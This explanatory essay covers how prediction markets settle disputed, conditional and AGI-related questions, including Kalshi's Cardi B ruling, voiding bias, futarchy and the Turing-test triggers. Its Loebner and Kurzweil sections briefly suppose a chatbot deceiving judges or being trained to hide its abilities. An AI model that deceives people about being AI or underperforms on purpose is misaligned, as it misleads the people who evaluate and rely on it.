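*Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?*, from the newsletter Event Horizon, points out that Kalshi's rules contradicted themselves, because one passage counted dancing as performing and another excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument. It was uncertain whether Cardi B sang, and the rules left unclear whether dancing was enough. Kalshi invoked Rule 6.3 and paid the last traded price, $0.26 for YES and $0.74 for NO, rather than estimating the probability that she sang or deciding how far her appearance amounted to a performance.

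More than half an hour after the show, traders were still exchanging millions of dollars on the question as the price moved up and down. Everyone could watch the footage by then, so they were largely betting on how Kalshi would interpret its rules. Kalshi then used those bets to set the $0.26 payout instead of making a ruling.

Polymarket's original rule required only that she perform "live and in person". The site later added a note that taking part without singing would count, and some traders complained that the note appeared after the show. Traders disputed the first proposed answer of YES, but it became final. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) reports that YES holders received the full $1.

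Some accounts misdescribed Kalshi's payout. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) called it essentially a refund, but a refund would have returned what each trader paid. The law firm Steptoe wrote that $20 worth of NO contracts returned $14.80 whatever their original price. That is correct for 20 contracts, but someone who spent $20 on NO at $0.50 had 40 contracts and received $29.60.

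The different settlements could also hurt a trader who had treated the two markets as the same bet. A YES share on Kalshi and a NO share on Polymarket should together have paid $1, but they paid $0.26, while the opposite pair paid $1.74. One Kalshi trader who held YES complained to the US derivatives regulator and sought $3,700.

### Percentages or a forced answer

Reeves considers a percentage fairer than a forced yes or no when neither side has clearly won. If an event three-quarters happened, settling at 75% gives each side a payout that matches the facts. A forced answer, like a threshold, can turn a tiny difference of judgement into a full win or loss.

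Manifold advises settling yes-or-no markets fully to YES or NO in most cases, for good reasons. As with survey markets, the price is no longer the chance of YES once traders expect partial settlements. A trader who pays 0.80 for a YES share loses money if the event mostly happens and the market settles at 75%. Percentages also let traders dispute five or ten points even when the case is clear. A creator who holds shares can adjust the percentage in their own favour, which is harder to spot than a plainly wrong YES or NO.

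### An AI system that meets three of four criteria

Both arguments apply to a market on whether an AI system will count as AGI by the end of 2030. Suppose that the description lists four criteria, the system meets three of them by the deadline, and the last price is 0.60. The creator could justify any of these settlements, depending on the rules and the evidence:

| Reason for the settlement | YES share pays | Result for a trader who paid 0.60 |
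|---|---|---|
| The rules require all four criteria | 0 | −0.60 |
| The system met three-quarters of the criteria | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Nobody has run the fourth test, and the creator thinks the system has a 90% chance of passing | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| The creator cannot decide and uses the last price | 0.60 | 0 |
| The creator cannot decide and splits evenly | 0.50 | −0.10 |

If the description requires all four criteria and the system has failed one, Manifold's advice is right and the answer is NO. Settling at 75% would take most of the payout from traders who had read the rules correctly.

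Reeves's argument is stronger if the description calls the criteria "signs of AGI" without saying how many the system must meet. A forced NO would then treat this system the same as one that met none. Even so, settling at 75% gives all the criteria equal weight. If three are written exams and the fourth is doing an ordinary office job for a year, a creator could reasonably think the system is less than halfway to AGI.

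If the fourth criterion is untested but someone is about to test it, the creator has reason to wait, provided the rules allow later evidence about what the system could do at the deadline. Otherwise 90% may be the fairest estimate, but the creator should explain that it is a probability, because readers could easily take it to mean that the system is 90% of the way to AGI.

Unclear rules distort the price well before settlement. Once the system has met three criteria and clearly failed the fourth, a trader might think the creator is equally likely to settle at 0 or at 75%. A YES share is then worth 0.375 to that trader, even though nobody disagrees about what the system can do. The creator could prevent this by stating at the start whether all four criteria are necessary or each one adds 25%. Under the second rule, the settlement percentage is the share of criteria met, and the price is a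 forecast of that share.

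## Markets that count only if a condition is met

In a conditional market, the site returns everyone's stake if the condition fails. One example is the question "If AGI arrives before 2035, will the US government own a leading AI company a year later?" Someone who buys a YES share at 0.50 receives 1 if AGI arrives in time and the government owns such a company a year later, and nothing if AGI arrives in time but the government does not own one. If AGI does not arrive in time, the market is void and the buyer gets the 0.50 back.

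### What the price means

A trader who buys YES at price p gains 1 − p if A and C both happen, loses p if C happens without A, and breaks even if C fails. Weighting each result by its probability gives the expected gain per share:

P(A and C) × (1 − p) − P(C without A) × p = P(C) × (P(A given C) − p)

P(A given C) is the probability of A among the cases where C happens. The break-even price p equals P(A given C), because the expected gain is then zero, however unlikely C is. If traders put the chance of AGI before 2035 at 20%, and think the government would own a leading company in 60% of the cases where AGI arrives, the price should be 0.60.

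With percentage settlement, the break-even price is the expected value of r given C. If a market on experts' P(doom) after AGI trades at 0.12, traders expect an answer of about 12% if AGI arrives. The price does not reflect how likely AGI is to arrive.

Replacing "if" with "and" changes the price a great deal. A market on "AGI arrives before 2035 and the US government owns a leading AI company a year later" settles NO if AGI is late, instead of refunding traders. If traders see a 0.2 chance of AGI before 2035 and would pay 0.60 for a YES share in the conditional market, a YES share in this market is worth 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, to them.

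The wording often leaves it unclear which of the two a creator meant. Commenters on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* discussed a market on whether the racehorse Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby. Forte dropped out on the morning of the race. One commenter wanted the market voided, arguing that most people would have understood the question as "if Forte runs" and that bookmakers usually void such bets. Another thought the answer was clearly NO.

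### A small reward for correcting the price

The probability of the condition does not affect the break-even price, but it does affect how much a trader can earn by correcting a mistake. If P(C) is 0.2, the true value is 0.6 and the price is 0.5, the expected gain on a YES share is

0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.02

The expected gain is 2 cents on a 50-cent stake, a return of 4% over the whole wait. The same error in an ordinary market would be worth 10 cents. If the condition had only a 2% chance of being met, the expected gain would be 0.2 cents, and few traders would bother to correct the error.

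Manifold's newsletter makes a similar point in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Its example is a market on whether a presidential candidate, if elected, would lead the country into a war by 2030, priced at 50% when the right figure is 80%. If the candidate has an even chance of winning, the newsletter argues, a trader who can earn 4% a year in a savings account has no reason to correct the price. The example is too pessimistic, because the expected gain on a 50-cent share is 15 cents, or 30%, while the savings would grow by about 22% in five years. If the candidate had a 20% chance of winning, the expected gain would be only 12%, and the savings account would be better.

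A conditional price is more reliable when the condition is likely to be met. When each of two conditions has about a 50% chance of being met, a large gap between their conditional prices can be informative, but a gap of a few points may be an error that nobody found worth correcting.

### When voiding favours one answer

Voiding distorts a price if it is more likely under one answer than the other. Suppose the true chance of YES is 60%, but the resolver voids 5% of the cases that should settle YES and 40% of those that should settle NO. Out of every 100 cases, 57 then settle YES and 24 settle NO. Traders lose or gain only in those 81 cases, so the break-even price is

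57 / (57 + 24) ≈ 0.70

If the resolver instead voided 20% of each group, 48 cases would settle YES and 32 would settle NO, and the price would be back at 0.60. Almost the same number of cases are void in both examples, so the distortion comes from voiding one group at a higher rate than the other.

Reeves gives the same principle as a rule of thumb, saying that voiding may be the least unfair choice if the problem that prompted it was equally likely whichever way the question turned out. In a later comment, Reeves suggests that the probability of voiding should be the same in every possible world the market is about.

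Reeves's headset market breaks this principle if the creator promises to void the market, instead of settling it at the market price, when a low price leads them not to buy the headset. A trader who thinks the creator has a 10% chance of being happy with the headset would normally buy NO. But if the trader is right and the price falls, the creator doesn't buy the headset and the trader only gets a refund. If the trader is wrong, other people may push the price back up, and the creator then buys the headset, likes it and settles the market as YES. Sceptical traders can lose but have little chance of winning, so they stay away and the price is too high.

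Announcing that rule before anyone traded, as the creator did, does not remove the bias. Advance notice does help with unlikely events that have no bearing on the answer. One commenter on Reeves's essay voids markets in such cases because traders find small chances hard to price, and Reeves accepted the practice as long as the condition would not bias the probability.

Dishonest creators can exploit voiding too. Reeves imagines someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on YES. When no aliens come, the creator says the word "aliens" was ambiguous and proposes refunding everyone. If traders put the chance of aliens at one in a thousand but expected the creator to void 99% of the cases without aliens, the break-even price of YES would be about 9%. Ordinary traders can try a milder version. They notice an ambiguity, bet on the side with the larger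 payout without asking the creator to clarify, and demand a void if the ruling goes against them.

Selective voiding may have affected Ford's internal markets in the 2000s, where employees traded on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* quotes a study of those markets by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who found that low and middling prices were far too optimistic. Features whose price fell below its starting level never reached the required level of customer interest. But Ford later told the researchers that it had not shown some of the features to customers, and it may have reversed those trades instead of paying NO holders. If Ford skipped the features that looked worst, traders had good reason to expect refunds on the likely failures, and their prices may have been sensible. The evidence is circumstantial,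 because nobody established which markets Ford had reversed.

### Three linked markets on corrigible AI

In 2025 Peter McCluskey drafted three linked Manifold markets about corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction by humans.

- **The corrigibility market** concerns whether the company that produces the first AGI will have made corrigibility its priority. It settles when Metaculus settles its own question on the date of the first general AI. The answer is YES if the company describes its safety approach as putting corrigibility above any other goal its AI might have. The AI has to be corrigible to some person or group, though not necessarily to its users.
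- **The consensus market** concerns whether experts will agree on how to make AI more capable safely. It settles a year after the Metaculus question.
- **The combined market** counts only if the corrigibility market settles YES. A year later it takes the same answer as the consensus market.

The corrigibility and consensus markets are void if no AI meets Metaculus's definition of AGI by 2050, and the combined market is then void as well. That leaves four possible results:

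| What happens | Corrigibility market | Consensus market | Combined market |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2050 | Void | Void | Void |
| AGI, from a company with other priorities | NO | YES or NO a year later | Void |
| AGI from a corrigibility-first company, then agreement | YES | YES | YES |
| AGI from a corrigibility-first company, no agreement | YES | NO | NO |

If there is no AGI by 2050, McCluskey never has to judge whether experts agree. If a company that did not put corrigibility first builds AGI, holders in the combined market can get their mana back immediately, while the consensus market runs for another year. McCluskey would then put a prepared question to three leading AI systems. If the company did put corrigibility first, one round of the systems' answers would settle both remaining markets.

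The prepared question is whether at least 90% of leading AI developers now back a clear plan to keep further advances safe. McCluskey tells the AI systems to interpret the question as people would have in March 2025. A plan is "safe" if at least two thirds of well-informed people think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and if delaying for more safety research would do little to lower P(doom). A "clear" plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the moon landing, or the Manhattan Project a year before Hiroshima.

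At the time, McCluskey would have used Perplexity with Claude, Perplexity with GPT-4.5, and DeepSeek R1. The draft has no rule for cases where the three disagree, but McCluskey planned to check their answers against discussions among human experts and to look for falling P(doom) forecasts on other prediction markets.

McCluskey also asked readers whether the consensus market should settle early if the answer looked like a clear YES. Early settlement would favour YES, because a plan that developers agreed on in March and abandoned in September would count, while a lack of agreement could count only at the end of the year. The risk of catastrophe would also favour YES. If AGI killed most people within the year, the right answer would be NO, but there might be nobody to settle the market or spend the winnings. Traders therefore have little reason to buy NO to cover that outcome, so the price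 of YES would be too high, as it is when a resolver voids some of the NO cases.

### Who can void a market, and what happens to earlier profits

Manifold allows only moderators and staff to void a market, and warns creators not to make markets that depend on voiding. If no AGI had arrived by 2050, McCluskey would need a moderator's help to void all three.

Doubt about whether a moderator will agree to void the market affects the price from the start. In the example of government ownership, the conditional price should be 0.60. If the creator had to settle NO whenever AGI failed to arrive, this would be an "and" market, with YES worth 0.12. A trader who thinks there is an even chance of a moderator agreeing to void would break even at 0.20, because the market would settle in 60% of all cases and pay YES holders in 12% of all cases. A reader who interpreted 0.20 as the chance of government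 ownership after AGI would be wrong by 40 points, even though traders had made no mistake.

When Manifold voids a market, it returns traders' mana and refunds the people who provided liquidity, including the cost of creating the market. It also takes back the profit of anyone who sold earlier, even if this leaves them with a negative balance. Suppose a trader buys 100 YES shares for M50 and sells them for M75 after the price rises. If Manifold voids the market a year later, it deducts the M25 profit, even though the trader predicted the price movement correctly. Reeves writes that this always surprises people.

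Real money makes the problem harder. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey, 2025) gives the same example in euros, except that the trader has withdrawn and spent the €25 profit. The platform can't easily recover the money, so it has to hold traders' profits until the condition is decided. Traders then can't use the money elsewhere, which gives them less reason to trade.

### Joint shares, conditional tokens and linked markets

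Bailey proposes replacing refunds with shares in every combination of events. For the question about AGI, there would be four types of share, covering AGI with and without government ownership and no AGI with and without it. Exactly one of the four would pay 1. The conditional probability comes from dividing two prices:

P(A given C) = P(A and C) / P(C) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

Traders can still protect themselves against the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive. The table shows three ways to buy YES when market prices imply that P(C) is 0.2 and P(A given C) is 0.5, so an "A and C" share costs 0.10. "No AGI" is a bundle containing one of each share that pays out if AGI doesn't arrive, and it costs 0.80.

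| Purchase | Cost | Receives if C fails | Receives if A and C | Receives if C without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 YES in a market with refunds | M50 | M50 | M100 | 0 |
| 100 "A and C" and 50 "no AGI" | M50 | M50 | M100 | 0 |
| 100 "A and C" alone | M10 | 0 | M100 | 0 |

The first two purchases pay the same in every outcome, so M40 of the M50 stake only buys the refund. A trader who thinks the true chance of A given C is 60% expects to gain M2 from any of the three purchases, which is 4% of a M50 stake but 20% of a M10 stake. Joint shares can therefore restore much of the reward that a conditional market loses, for a trader willing to lose the stake if AGI is late.

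They also solve the problem of early sellers. If the conditional price rises to 0.75 and the trader sells, under Bailey's design the trader gets back the original M50 and keeps 25 shares that each pay M1 if AGI arrives. The trader can hold those shares or sell them for about M5, and nobody has to reverse a trade.

Dividing the price of "A and C" by the price of C is less reliable when C is unlikely. If the first price is a cent too high and the second a cent too low, the result is 0.13 / 0.19, or 68%. With the opposite errors it is 52%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* found that Kalshi contracts combining results from different games cost systematically more than the separate prices multiplied together. If the same were true of "A and C", the conditional estimate would be too high. Bailey adds that shares in an unlikely option may trade very little.

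Conditional tokens refund traders if the condition isn't met, without dividing prices or reversing trades. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the example of deciding whether to move troops. A trader can split a dollar into one note that pays $1 if the troops move and another that pays $1 if they don't. Traders use the "if troops move" notes to buy shares in "war and troops move". If a share costs 0.30 of a note, the estimated chance of war if the troops move is 30%.

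The blockchain platform Seer works this way. According to Seer's *Glossary*, a user can split a deposit into tokens for each possible result of a "parent" market and use one type of token to trade in a market that depends on that result. If the result doesn't happen, those tokens and everything bought with them become worthless, but a user who kept the tokens for the other results gets the original deposit back because one type pays out. According to Seer's *Conditional Markets*, people can also buy the token for a single result on its own, and they lose what they paid if that result doesn't happen.

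Tokens can also depend on several conditions. In older systems, a token for "Alice is chosen and the score is high" could exist in two versions, depending on which condition came first, and holders could not exchange one for the other. Gnosis' *Motivation* explains that its framework treats both as the same token, so trading is no longer split between them. Polymarket uses Gnosis' framework for its shares but leaves out parent conditions. Polymarket's *Combinatorial Positions* describes "and" markets, whose contracts pay YES only if every part of a combination comes true.

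McCluskey's design is a chain of linked markets, which needs no special software. Suppose the corrigibility market trades at 0.125, the consensus market at 0.25 and the combined market at 0.34. Traders then expect agreement in 34% of cases where a corrigibility-first company builds AGI. The prices also imply a figure for every other company:

(0.25 − 0.125 × 0.34) / 0.875 ≈ 0.24

However, each added condition makes the last market less likely to count. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, the combined market counts in only 10% of cases (0.8 × 0.125), so a trader who corrects a ten-cent error in its price earns one cent on average. A wrong ruling on one condition also affects every market that depends on it. For example, a wrong ruling on the company's priorities would either void the combined market or make it count when it should have been void.

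### Why a conditional price is not a causal effect

A gap of 34% to 24% looks like evidence that making corrigibility the priority helps experts to agree. McCluskey's title for the combined market, "Will prioritizing corrigible AI produce safe results?", encourages that reading. But the same prices could arise if corrigibility made no difference at all. Imagine that half the futures with AGI are cautious and half are hasty:

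| | Cautious futures | Hasty futures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first AGI's maker puts corrigibility first | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that experts agree, whatever the maker does | 40% | 10% |

Of 1,000 such futures, 125 have a corrigibility-first company, and 100 of those are cautious. Experts agree in 42.5 of the 125 (34%) and in 207.5 of the other 875 (24%). General caution explains the whole gap, so a company that switched to corrigibility would not change the chance that experts agree. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an earlier example. The chance of a nuclear attack is 1/3 if Hillary Clinton wins an election and 1/4 if Jeb Bush wins, although the choice between them has no effect on the risk.

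*Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, discusses a play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. The prices do not show whether the chances differ because a no-fly zone might lead to clashes that escalate, or because declaring one might reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and likely to take other risks.

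Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the problem remains even if people promise to follow the market, as in futarchy, Hanson's proposal for a government that adopts whichever policies conditional markets favour. In its example, traders bet on two coins landing heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. If traders discover coin B's nature before the market closes, its price will rise if it always lands heads and fall if it always lands tails. A buyer of coin B therefore wins in the first case and gets a refund in the second, so coin B is worth more than coin A despite its lower chance of heads.

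Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold, with coin B's nature due to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. The market price for coin B rose to about 90%. This is an extreme case of selective voiding, because traders get a refund in nearly every case where coin B would have resolved NO.

Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts can fix this while low prices still lead to refunds. Two people may agree about everything that happens when the market counts but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where it is void. Both get the same refund in those cases, so both will offer the same price, and the price cannot reflect their disagreement.

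In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased but attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. He would avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision just before it happens. If the right moment is uncertain, each market can include the option to wait, so that every decision follows directly from current prices. In Bailey's experiment, the prices reflected the coins' true chances by the close, which supports Hanson's explanation.

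*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that bias can arise even when the market makes the decision. Suppose a government proposes a bronze bull in Times Square that would waste half a billion dollars. If traders believe that markets approve such projects only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. They will then pay more for shares that count only if the bull goes ahead, and those higher prices will get it approved. It is unknown how often this would happen in practice, since hardly anyone has governed by futarchy.

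When a decision is made at random, traders can't infer anything else from it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast may not reward honest forecasts, while adding a random element can. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that every option must have some chance of being chosen, and that rewards must be larger for options with a smaller chance. Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. On a 20, a coin flip determines the decision and the bets count. On any other roll, everybody gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely.

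That removes the bias, but traders get a refund 95% of the time. Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggest running 1,000 markets and voiding all but one at random, so that traders can use the same money in every market. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes something less demanding: randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have approved. This gives sound estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens with one may still be biased.

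Hanson's remedies work best for a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, because the board can fix a date and roll a die. Nobody can schedule or randomize when AGI arrives or which company builds it first. Dynomight's objection therefore applies fully to McCluskey's combined market, and its price is best treated like a correlation in a survey.

A creator could try to separate the explanations by running one combined market for cautious futures and another for hasty ones, if the rules could define the difference. In the example above, each price would match the general rate for its own group, 40% or 10%, and the apparent benefit of corrigibility would disappear. But the market for hasty futures would count only 2% of the time, so a trader who corrected a ten-cent error in it would earn a fifth of a cent on average.

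## Deciding when AI has reached the named level

McCluskey's three markets, like most markets on what happens after AGI, cannot settle until someone establishes that AGI has arrived. A market's trigger is the event or test used to establish this.

Market creators mostly use one of five triggers: a set of tests that one system must pass, a contest in which AI imitates a person, a definition in ordinary prose, a company's announcement, or a composite score. A few tie the trigger to the price of another market. A trigger can fire before AI has the abilities the creator had in mind, years after it has them, or never.

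### Two sets of tests

The best-known sets of tests come from two 2020 Metaculus questions on when the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system will appear. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the rules of the weaker question, which has four items that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four harder items that only some people need to be able to complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Barnett's rules in full.

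Both sets include a Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with people and machines and try to tell which is which. Metaculus settles each question as a whole, not item by item, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on what AI systems can do in late 2026.

| Question | Item | Probable obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Nobody runs the contest any more |
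| Weakly general | Score 90% on a Winograd test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to | None |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Proving what was in the training data |
| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Possibly ability, possibly lack of a test |
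| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Somebody has to stage it |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people | Probably ability |
| General | Score 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a large question-and-answer exam | Publishing a score for every subject |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Running an old test on a new system |

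Four of the eight items (pronouns, SAT mathematics, MMLU and programming) are probably within AI's ability. But the SAT item may be impossible to meet as written, because developers train large models on much of the public internet, which contains many old exams, and rarely publish a list of their training data.

Assembling the model Ferrari is the task most likely to be beyond current systems, because a robot has to handle many small parts accurately for a long time. It is harder to tell whether Montezuma's Revenge is beyond them. Programs have usually needed enormous practice to do well at it, so the 100-hour limit tests how fast a system learns. But a company selling AI to businesses also has little reason to find out whether its model can pass.

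Under the rules, a single "unified" system has to do everything in the set. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question and describe what it sees during a game. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave this requirement and Montezuma's Revenge as the reasons for betting NO. Requiring every item also delays a YES resolution. If each of four items independently had a 90% chance of being tested within a year of becoming feasible, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were tested in time.

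Neither question requires anyone to run the tests. Under the rules of both, a "confident credible statement" by the developer that its system could meet the criteria is enough. An overconfident company could therefore cause a question to resolve too early, although few companies have a reason to make claims about an Atari game or a model car. If there is a dispute over the weaker question, its author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on the answer. A committee of the same kind can resolve the harder question without waiting for a demonstration or a statement.

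Both questions were still open in June 2026, when Metaculus' median dates were June 23, 2028 for the weakly general system and February 2033 for the general one. Sixteen months earlier, the median had been 2026 in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and April 2030 for the harder question, so both dates had moved back by more than sixteen months. AI improved a great deal in that time. Some forecasters may have expected even faster progress, but others had probably concluded that AI would have the abilities before it was shown to pass the tests. McCluskey's markets start from the harder question, so any delay in resolving it would delay them too.

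An AI might also pass the same set of tests before it reaches the named level. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* settles when Metaculus settles the harder question. It settles NO if its creator then feels comfortable calling the system AGI, and YES if calling it AGI seems absurd. In doubtful cases, the creator may void the market or settle it at a percentage, probably the average answer from a few AI safety researchers. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether anything besides scale and resources stops the system from running a company or developing new medicines.

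In April 2026 the price was 76%, though only seven people had traded. They evidently thought a system could pass an exam, a programming test, a long conversation and a model-building task and still be far from AGI. The tests could also be slow, because an AI might gain most of the abilities people care about years before anyone has it build a model Ferrari.

### A silver medal from a contest that had ended

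Hugh Loebner's prize for human-like chatbots began in 1991. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the format of the 2018 finals. In each of four rounds, each of the four judges had 25 minutes to question one chatbot and one person. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers held the contest once more, in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it.

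According to the post, even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by chance. If judges cannot tell a chatbot from a person, each has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly. The chance that at least two of four judges do so is 11/16, or 69%, so a perfect imitator would miss the medal nearly a third of the time. This matters because the Metaculus item requires a system to pass "reliably".

A chatbot also has to hide its abilities. Steve Worswick, who built the 2018 winner, said that somebody who gives the exact population of Norway does not seem very human. A more capable system could therefore do worse on this test, unless its developer trained it to appear less capable.

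On September 24, 2021, Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. The question was due to close in 2025, but Metaculus settled it as ambiguous on October 27, 2021, probably because the prize was no longer offered.

The Turing test item in the weakly general question can still be met because it calls for a test "of the type" that would win silver, so another organiser's contest could count. That wording also makes it harder to judge whether a given contest is similar enough. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters. As of December 2024, it had closed at 60% but had not been settled.

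### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet through Long Bets, its programme of public wagers, and the stake of $20,000 will go to charity. The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) are unusually detailed:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on a committee, in person or through a representative, and those two members choose a third. The foundation steps in if anyone is unavailable or the two cannot agree.
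2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
4. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.

The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges. Its median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two human foils, so fooling the judges is not enough if every real person seems more human.

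A session consists of at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews. The general rules are unclear on whether the computer must pass one trial or all of them, and leave the detailed procedures to the committee. The difference could decide the bet. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of taking the computer for a person, the computer fools at least two judges in 65% of trials. It would do so at least once in three trials 96% of the time, but in all three only 27% of the time.

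The bet has an advantage over the Metaculus questions because its rules provide for a final session in 2029. Any committee member may call for an earlier session but must find the money for it, and the foundation need not hold more than two before the final one. If AI could have passed in 2026 but nobody paid for an early session, the trigger would come three years late.

The bet's condition might also never be met. The computer wins only by deceiving the judges, and AI companies train their models to be honest about being AI. One commenter on Manifold concluded that nobody would build a sufficiently deceptive system, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter" however clever AI becomes. Another thought one of the two men might concede without a test. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* settles YES only if the foundation announces a win for Kurzweil,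 so a concession could settle it even if no machine faced the judges. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* accepts an equivalent test if Long Bets no longer exists, so a machine could still pass without the official test.

A premature, mistaken announcement of a pass is less likely with this version of the test than with looser ones. In 2014, some people announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil did not accept the claim, although it would have helped his side, and he expected a long run of dubious claims.

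In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance of a pass at 85%. Manifold traders put it at 54% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of markets. The figures are eight months apart, so the gap may reflect a change in opinion over time as well as a difference between the sites.

### "AGI When?" and its headline year

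Manifold's *AGI When?*, subtitled "High Quality Turing Test", supplies the date for a large countdown clock on the site's AI page. It settles on the year in which an AI system exists that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test. The description refers traders to the Kurzweil–Kapor rules or a similar Metaculus question by Barnett for the details, without specifying which applies. The criteria are still a draft and may change "to better match the spirit of the question".

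When a trader asked who was organising a test for this market, and how anyone could know that existing AI would not pass, another replied that there were probably no plans. The correct answer is the year in which a capable system *exists*, which makes the question harder to settle. If somebody runs the first proper test in 2029 and the AI passes easily, the right answer might be 2027, and there would be no way to find out.

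Some traders saw early evidence in a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which participants picked GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time. Others objected that the conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were not experts. The same result might have met the condition in a more loosely worded market in 2025.

By 2026 traders were more worried that the market would settle late. One sold M163 of YES shares after deciding that settlement depended on someone bothering to run the test and someone building an advanced model willing to deceive. The trader thought these requirements could delay settlement by years and were unrelated to when AGI would arrive.

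The market also has no answer for "never" or "after 2050". Its last answer is 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later" because of a clarification that appears in the comments but not in the description. This matters to anyone betting against early AGI. Daniel Reeves, who wrote the essay against voiding markets, had bet a lot of mana on every year after 2025 before he noticed that those shares might be worthless if AGI arrived in 2051.

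The headline year is easy to misread because it is a mean, although the description says the market is meant to find the community's median prediction. The site calculates it by multiplying each year by its price and adding the results. In 2025 a trader noticed that the headline was 2031 even though the years 2025 to 2029 had a combined price of 62%. The median was therefore 2029 or earlier, at least two years before the headline year.

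Because 2049 is so far from the other likely years, the price of that one answer has a strong effect on the mean. Suppose that traders are divided between 2030 and "2049 or later". If the last answer has a share w of the probability, the headline is

2030 + 19w

The headline date is the mean, which is 2038 with 42% on the last answer, 2049, and 2046 with 84% on it. The median stays at 2030 until that percentage passes 50%, then jumps to 2049. In the mean, anyone who expects 2080, or no test at all, also counts as having answered 2049.

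The year Manifold displayed was 2031 in April 2025 and 2034 a month later. It had reached 2038 by March 2026 and 2046 by May 2026. An eight-year shift in two months, while AI was improving, is hard to explain by new information about what AI can do. Traders who doubt that anyone will run the test have good reason to buy the last answer, and if they did, the displayed year mostly reflected those doubts.

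### A definition in prose: the RemNi markets

The Manifold user RemNi created a market called "Will we get AGI before…?" for each of a long run of years up to 2048, and a shorter series on ASI. The AGI markets share a one-paragraph definition, which describes AI that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems "much like a human being". The abilities it lists include learning quickly and learning from experience. Each market settles YES if somebody creates such a system and announces it publicly before the year in the title.

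A prose definition can cover abilities that no test measures well, and it can't become obsolete in the way a prize can. But when it counts as met depends on the reader. In February 2026, *Nature* published an article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, and a trader posted it under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*. The market's price was still only 3% afterwards. A group of AI agents that traded on the site also argued in the comments that they were not AGI because they could not learn from their mistakes without taking notes.

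RemNi had told traders that no list of criteria seemed quite right yet and promised to stay close to the general consensus, but then deleted the account. This left no one to resolve the markets or answer questions. Traders had exchanged M290,000 in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* alone.

Reeves, also a moderator, led the discussion about what to do. The first proposal was to make the whole series mirror "AGI When?". Reeves argued that that market was prominent, that people could ask questions there, and that nothing short of true AGI was likely to survive hours of questioning by an AI expert.

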